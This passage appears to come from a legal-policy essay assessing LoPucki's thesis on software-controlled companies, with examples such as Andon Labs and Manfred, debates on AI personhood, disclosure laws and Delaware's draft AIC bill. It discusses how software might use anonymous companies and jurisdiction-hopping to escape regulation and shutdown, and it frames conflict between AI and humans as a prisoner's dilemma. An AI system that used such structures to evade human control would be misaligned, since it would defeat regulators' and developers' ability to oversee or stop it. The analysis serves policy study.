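Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs' businesses have no human "decision-makers", which sounds close to LoPucki's definition. But Blooloop's *Andon Market* reported that Andon Labs signed the lease for the San Francisco shop, and Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reported that it formally employs the two workers whom Luna hired. The shop is Andon Labs' experiment, and nothing suggests that the company has given up the power to change the software or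 close the shop.

Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Ben's Bites' *Inside Andon Market*, and Anthropic controls that model. Any company that rents its AI this way depends on a developer who can change the model or cut off access. To meet LoPucki's definition, an initiator would probably need a model the company could run on its own computers, and would then have to give up the ability to modify it.

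A better-publicised candidate is Manfred, an AI agent built on ClawBank, a financial service for agents. Claw Times (2026) reported that on May 1, 2026, Manfred formed an American LLC that it owns, got a tax number, and opened a bank account and a digital wallet, with no human instructing it at any step.

That cannot be literally true, because software cannot own a company. The report does not identify the LLC's members, and it says a human must co-sign the initial filing. It also says ClawBank planned to give Manfred full cryptocurrency trading abilities by the end of May, which suggests people could still modify the software. On this evidence, Manfred does not meet LoPucki's definition. But the case supports his argument about identity, because software would need a tax number and a bank account to take part in ordinary business.

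### Two later views of legal rights for AI

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre reach a conclusion close to LoPucki's in *The Rights Monster* (2026). They argue that making today's most advanced AI systems legal persons would be both unjustified and disastrous. Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI.

Hoel and Aguirre consider two kinds of personhood. Humans have "natural" personhood, which they connect to consciousness. They think that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would not have the right kind of consciousness to be a person, partly because these systems work in swarms. Companies have "juristic" personhood. The part of the paper closest to "Algorithmic Entities" is its discussion of "machine corporations", which considers what would happen if AI systems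 had juristic personhood too. Hoel and Aguirre recommend, among other things, control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that people can read.

Hoel and LoPucki differ about where the danger would come from. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel expects individuals, companies and AI systems to campaign soon for AI systems to be given legal personhood. LoPucki thinks existing law makes a campaign unnecessary. If he is right, refusing to recognise AI systems as persons would not be enough. The recommendation that humans control companies would matter more, and governments would need a way to enforce it.

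Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, come close to the opposite conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They share LoPucki's fear that advanced AI systems will pursue goals that humans do not want and that the resulting conflict could be catastrophic. But they argue that existing law makes this conflict more likely.

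Salib and Goldstein compare conflict between humans and AI systems to a prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. An AI system that cannot own anything or enforce a promise has little to gain from cooperating with humans, who can switch it off at any time. They would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Humans and AI systems could then trade, and each side would lose future gains if it attacked.

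These are largely the same rights that LoPucki fears software will get by controlling a company. LoPucki thinks an algorithmic entity is hard to deter because it has almost nothing to lose, whereas Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have property and trading relationships so that the systems have something to lose. Their argument is more convincing for an AI system that people can identify and hold to its agreements than for the companies LoPucki describes. A program that can abandon one anonymous company and form another for a small fee has little reason to protect its reputation.

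Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could require an off-switch even for AI systems with the fundamental rights of natural persons. The switch would suspend the system reversibly, with legal safeguards, and they accept that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. For an algorithmic entity, the greater difficulty would be practical, since officials would first have to discover that software controlled the company and then find every copy of that software.

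## Why LoPucki expects regulation to fail, and the changes he proposes

LoPucki does not expect governments to be able to stop algorithmic entities. Charter competition gives them little reason to act, and companies can escape a government's rules by changing where they are registered. He also thinks governments will have no way to find the companies that break the rules, because companies can hide who controls them.

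### Moving a company's registration

LoPucki describes several ways an existing company can change where it is registered, and therefore which company law governs it. It can sell its assets to a new company abroad, merge with a foreign company, or convert into one. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register there while it continues to exist under foreign law, so it has a second registration to rely on if the first jurisdiction becomes hostile.

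LoPucki checked which of these methods were available in the eight jurisdictions he had surveyed. In the table, "both ways" means companies can enter and leave.

| Jurisdiction | Sale of assets | Merger | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways |
| Ras Al Khaimah | Both ways | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Both ways | Both ways, European and treaty countries only | In only, same countries |
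| China | No | No | No |
| Germany | Both ways | Both ways, European and treaty countries only | Both ways, same countries |
| Japan | No | No | No |
| India | Both ways | Both ways, in two steps | Both ways, in two steps |
| Switzerland | Both ways | Both ways | Out only |

Six of the eight allow movement in both directions, though LoPucki only assumes this for Ras Al Khaimah, because its rules do not mention such sales. Britain's entries for merger and conversion rested on European law and lapsed after it left the European Union, but companies there can still sell their assets. LoPucki suggests that China and Japan are the exceptions because they use company law to control foreign investment, not to raise revenue.

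LoPucki concludes that rules against algorithmic entities could not work until "substantially all jurisdictions adopted them". This is too strong, because registering in another jurisdiction does not move a company's physical assets, such as a warehouse, and LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever remains within its borders. The government can also set conditions for doing business there. He replies that governments seldom use this power over companies registered elsewhere, and that the existing exceptions mostly concern matters such as shareholder meetings, which are unimportant to a company run by software.

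But a government could set a more useful condition, such as requiring every company that does business there to name a human who controls it. That would seriously constrain a company with shops and employees, but it would have much less effect on an online business that kept few assets in any one country.

### Hiding who controls a company

To enforce such a condition, officials would need to know each company's beneficial owner. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as a human being. LoPucki points out that a disclosure rule would therefore force an algorithmic entity to either admit that no human controlled it or falsely name someone. Lying would be risky because investigators report that people who front for criminal companies usually confess when the police confront them.

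When LoPucki wrote, probably no American state required companies to disclose their beneficial owners. International standards required firms that form companies for clients to check the clients' identities. A group led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman tested these firms by sending 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 of them in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent required no identity documents at all. American firms had the worst record in the world, and Delaware's had the worst in the United States.

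An earlier and much smaller experiment by Sharman suggests that opening a bank account may be harder than forming a company. He approached 54 firms in 22 countries and received 45 valid replies. Seventeen firms would form a company without certified proof of identity, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account. LoPucki is right that an initiator needs to find only one careless firm, but the company would still need a bank or have to operate without one.

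Anonymity was also less complete abroad than in Delaware. In six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions, the government could see who owned a company, and in three of those the public could too. He acknowledges that this access would make it easier to discover two companies that own each other.

### The four changes

LoPucki lists four changes in the law that would be needed to prevent algorithmic entities or to control them.

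The first is direct regulation of artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Governments would require certain features in its programming and verify that developers had installed them. These requirements would limit what the software could do whether or not it controlled a company. LoPucki expects opposition because the limits could weaken software-controlled weapons and slow innovation.

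LoPucki acknowledges that governments might succeed in regulating software directly, but assumes for the purposes of the article that they will not. His pessimism about AI regulation is therefore partly an assumption, whereas he argues in detail for his pessimism about company law.

The second change is a ban on algorithmic control of companies. It would stop software from committing crimes for which no human is responsible, and from using a company's legal rights to resist regulation. Legislatures would have to amend thousands of company laws, and an initiator could buy a charter from any government that refused. American constitutional law might also hinder the ban, because states may not obstruct interstate commerce or deny companies equal protection, and Delaware's Supreme Court has held that the Constitution requires the internal affairs doctrine.

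Third, every company would have to reveal its beneficial owners, so that the police could identify those with no human controller. LoPucki thinks the main obstacle is that many customers buy charters for the anonymity. Disclosure would expose bribery, money laundering and terrorism as well as control by software, so it would have powerful opponents who do not care about AI. He adds that governments would also have to check identity documents with the authorities that issued them, then judge whether the people named could plausibly be in control.

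The fourth change is automatic international cooperation to trace money across borders in real time. A program can move money faster than investigators can ask a foreign government for help. Such cooperation would require changes to treaties, and LoPucki says little about how governments could agree on them.

LoPucki presents these changes more as conditions for success than as a programme he expects anyone to carry out. He writes that charter competition makes such changes to company law "impossible", and that ending the competition would be "almost impossible" because it would be so disruptive. His argument implies that reform would work only if the competition ended or nearly every government acted together. Governments are very unlikely to act together on a complete ban, but each could require disclosure on its own and still learn something about the companies it charters.

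### How far Bayern came to agree

In 2015, Shawn Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" if they disliked companies without members. LoPucki objected that Bayern had not explained what the amendment would contain or how it would work.

By 2019, Bayern had come much closer to LoPucki's view. He wrote that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" would prevent autonomous entities, and emphasised that courts would struggle to distinguish autonomous companies from nearly autonomous ones. In 2021, Bayern called these structures "very hard to prevent" because there are so many ways to build them and so many jurisdictions.

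The two positions are partly compatible. A legislature could easily write a time limit for memberless LLCs that no private agreement could override. It would have much more trouble drafting a rule that covered every arrangement with the same effect and didn't disrupt ordinary businesses.

LoPucki and Bayern now agree that a narrow amendment in one state would achieve little. LoPucki emphasises the money governments earn from charters, while Bayern emphasises how flexible company law has become. Bayern also observed that Vermont and Wyoming had passed laws that came close to protecting the structures he describes. Those laws lend some support to LoPucki's prediction that states will accommodate new kinds of company before they restrict them.

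### Disclosure laws in the United States and Britain

The best test of LoPucki's forecast is beneficial ownership disclosure, the change he thought would make algorithmic entities visible. In 2018, he wrote that it was "not a presently viable reform" in the United States. A disclosure bill had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and he cited a 2016 estimate that an earlier version had a 1 percent chance of passing.

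Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021, as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. The act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. It does not prove the 1 percent estimate wrong, because the estimate concerned a particular bill in an earlier Congress. But LoPucki had used the estimate as evidence that reform was making no progress, and Congress enacted the reform three years later.

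The act was also stronger than the 2017 bill that LoPucki called "minimalist". That bill would have left the states to collect the information and would not have required copies of identity documents. Under the act, companies reported to a single federal database and had to submit an image of a passport, driving licence or similar document. When reporting began in January 2024, the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file in the first year. It also told companies that it expected each to have at least one human in substantial control. An algorithmic entity would have had to contradict or evade that assumption.

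Then, in March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report their owners, and they could leave out American ones. An initiator could again form an LLC in Delaware without telling the federal government who controlled it.

LoPucki was therefore wrong about whether Congress would act but closer to right about the outcome. The cause fits his theory less well, because the exemption did not come from a state competing with other states for registrations. Small-business groups had challenged the act in court, and the Treasury presented the exemption as relief from a burden on American businesses. Since an agency created the exemption, a later administration could try to reverse it without a new statute from Congress.

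The rest of the rule is also awkward for LoPucki, because it required companies chartered abroad to disclose their owners if they did business in the United States, and he said governments rarely impose that kind of condition. The federal government showed that it could demand this information from foreign companies, even though it chose not to demand it from domestic ones.

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Since 2016 it has required companies to identify the people with significant control over them. In November 2025 it began requiring those people and company directors to verify their identities, with a one-year transition for existing companies. Britain charters companies cheaply and in large numbers, so LoPucki's theory suggests it would avoid such checks, but it adopted them after years of concern about false names on its register.

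The checks would make it harder for a program to invent a human director, but would not reveal whether a real director was taking orders from software. Britain has thus adopted much of LoPucki's third change but not his second.

### Delaware's plan for companies managed by AI

Delaware, meanwhile, is considering a way to charter companies that AI agents manage. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was working on a "regulatory sandbox", which lets businesses run supervised tests under relaxed rules. That work led to a draft bill dated June 2, 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

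An AI agent would be the company's manager and run its business without routine human supervision. Each AIC would have exactly one member, which could replace the agent, change its abilities or dissolve the company. During the trial, the member would have to be a Delaware company or similar entity, with a human contact for the state and a human representative to act for it. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve. One AIC could not be the member of another, so two of them could not own each other.

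Under these rules, an AIC would not be an algorithmic entity, because the member would keep the power to change the software. But the draft does not expressly require a human to own the member, so an ordinary LLC with no human owner might be able to apply. It would still have to supply the human contact and representative and persuade a state committee to approve it.

The AIC would be liable for its own debts and wrongs. Its member would usually be protected from that liability as long as the company had enough capital, and would have to add money when it did not. The protection would not apply if the member used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allowed business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Under the draft, an AI agent would also be presumed to intend its actions and the consequences a sensible person would foresee. This presumption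 would help someone sue the company, but would not by itself make the member responsible for a crime.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called the protection excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The capital requirement partly addresses LoPucki's complaint about dangerous businesses with almost no assets. It is unclear how much the requirement would help, because the draft lets Delaware's Secretary of State set the minimum amount.

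A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would approve each applicant, and each test could last up to 24 months. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut down the agent. The Secretary could suspend a test immediately and order the company to dissolve, for example if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its member's name and explain that it was part of a temporary trial.

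The public would see much less than the state would. The company's name, member and purpose would appear in its founding document, but the records participants gave regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share those records with other agencies, including foreign regulators. Rejected applicants and critics could not use the state's ordinary procedure for asking a court to review the committee's decisions.

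Some of this fits LoPucki's prediction well. John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argued in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that attempts to prohibit such businesses were unlikely to succeed and that Delaware should lead. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, pointed out a conflict of interest, because one author would run the programme and the other founded "the firm building it". State senator Stephanie Hansen said the trial would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News.

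Money is part of the appeal. Patibanda-Sanchez has mentioned the fees AICs could bring in. Each would pay an annual tax of $1,000, more than three times what Delaware's LLCs and partnerships pay on average. The committee could also exempt participants from state regulations and licensing rules if the responsible agencies agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law.

The supervision does not fit LoPucki's theory, which predicts ever fewer restrictions, because an AIC would face far more of them than an ordinary Delaware LLC. Businesses might accept them in return for legal certainty and relief from other rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also argue that a recognised legal identity would make an AI agent's conduct traceable and give injured people someone to sue. LoPucki fears the opposite, that a company would help to conceal the software.

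Their argument holds only for businesses that choose the new form. The draft would not stop anyone from putting software in charge of an ordinary LLC. An initiator who wanted secrecy would therefore have no reason to apply for an AIC, and Delaware would be supervising the operators most willing to accept supervision.

Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that no legislator had introduced the Delaware bill as of November 19, 2026. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

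On October 26, Representative James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reported that Comer warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Such a law could override charter competition within the United States, which LoPucki thought Congress would not do. But the inquiry is still far from producing a law, and Comer will soon lose the chairmanship to the Democrat Robert Garcia (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*).

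Delaware could also face foreign competition. A 2026 proposal in Argentina would provide for non-human companies. If another government offered similar charters with less supervision, Delaware would have to decide whether to keep its safeguards or relax them to attract customers. That choice would test LoPucki's theory more directly than the Delaware draft alone.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have instead passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws would block the direct recognition that Hoel and Aguirre oppose, but they probably do not apply to the companies LoPucki describes, because the legal person in those cases is the company, not the software. An Idaho court could hold that a program has no rights of its own and still enforce a contract with an LLC that the program controls.

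A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 came closer to LoPucki's second change. Besides denying AI legal personhood, it would bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of companies. That would rule out an AIC in Ohio, but it may not cover an LLC that has no appointed manager and whose operating agreement commits it to follow a program's output. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company registered in Delaware could also argue that Delaware's law, not Ohio's, determines who may manage it.
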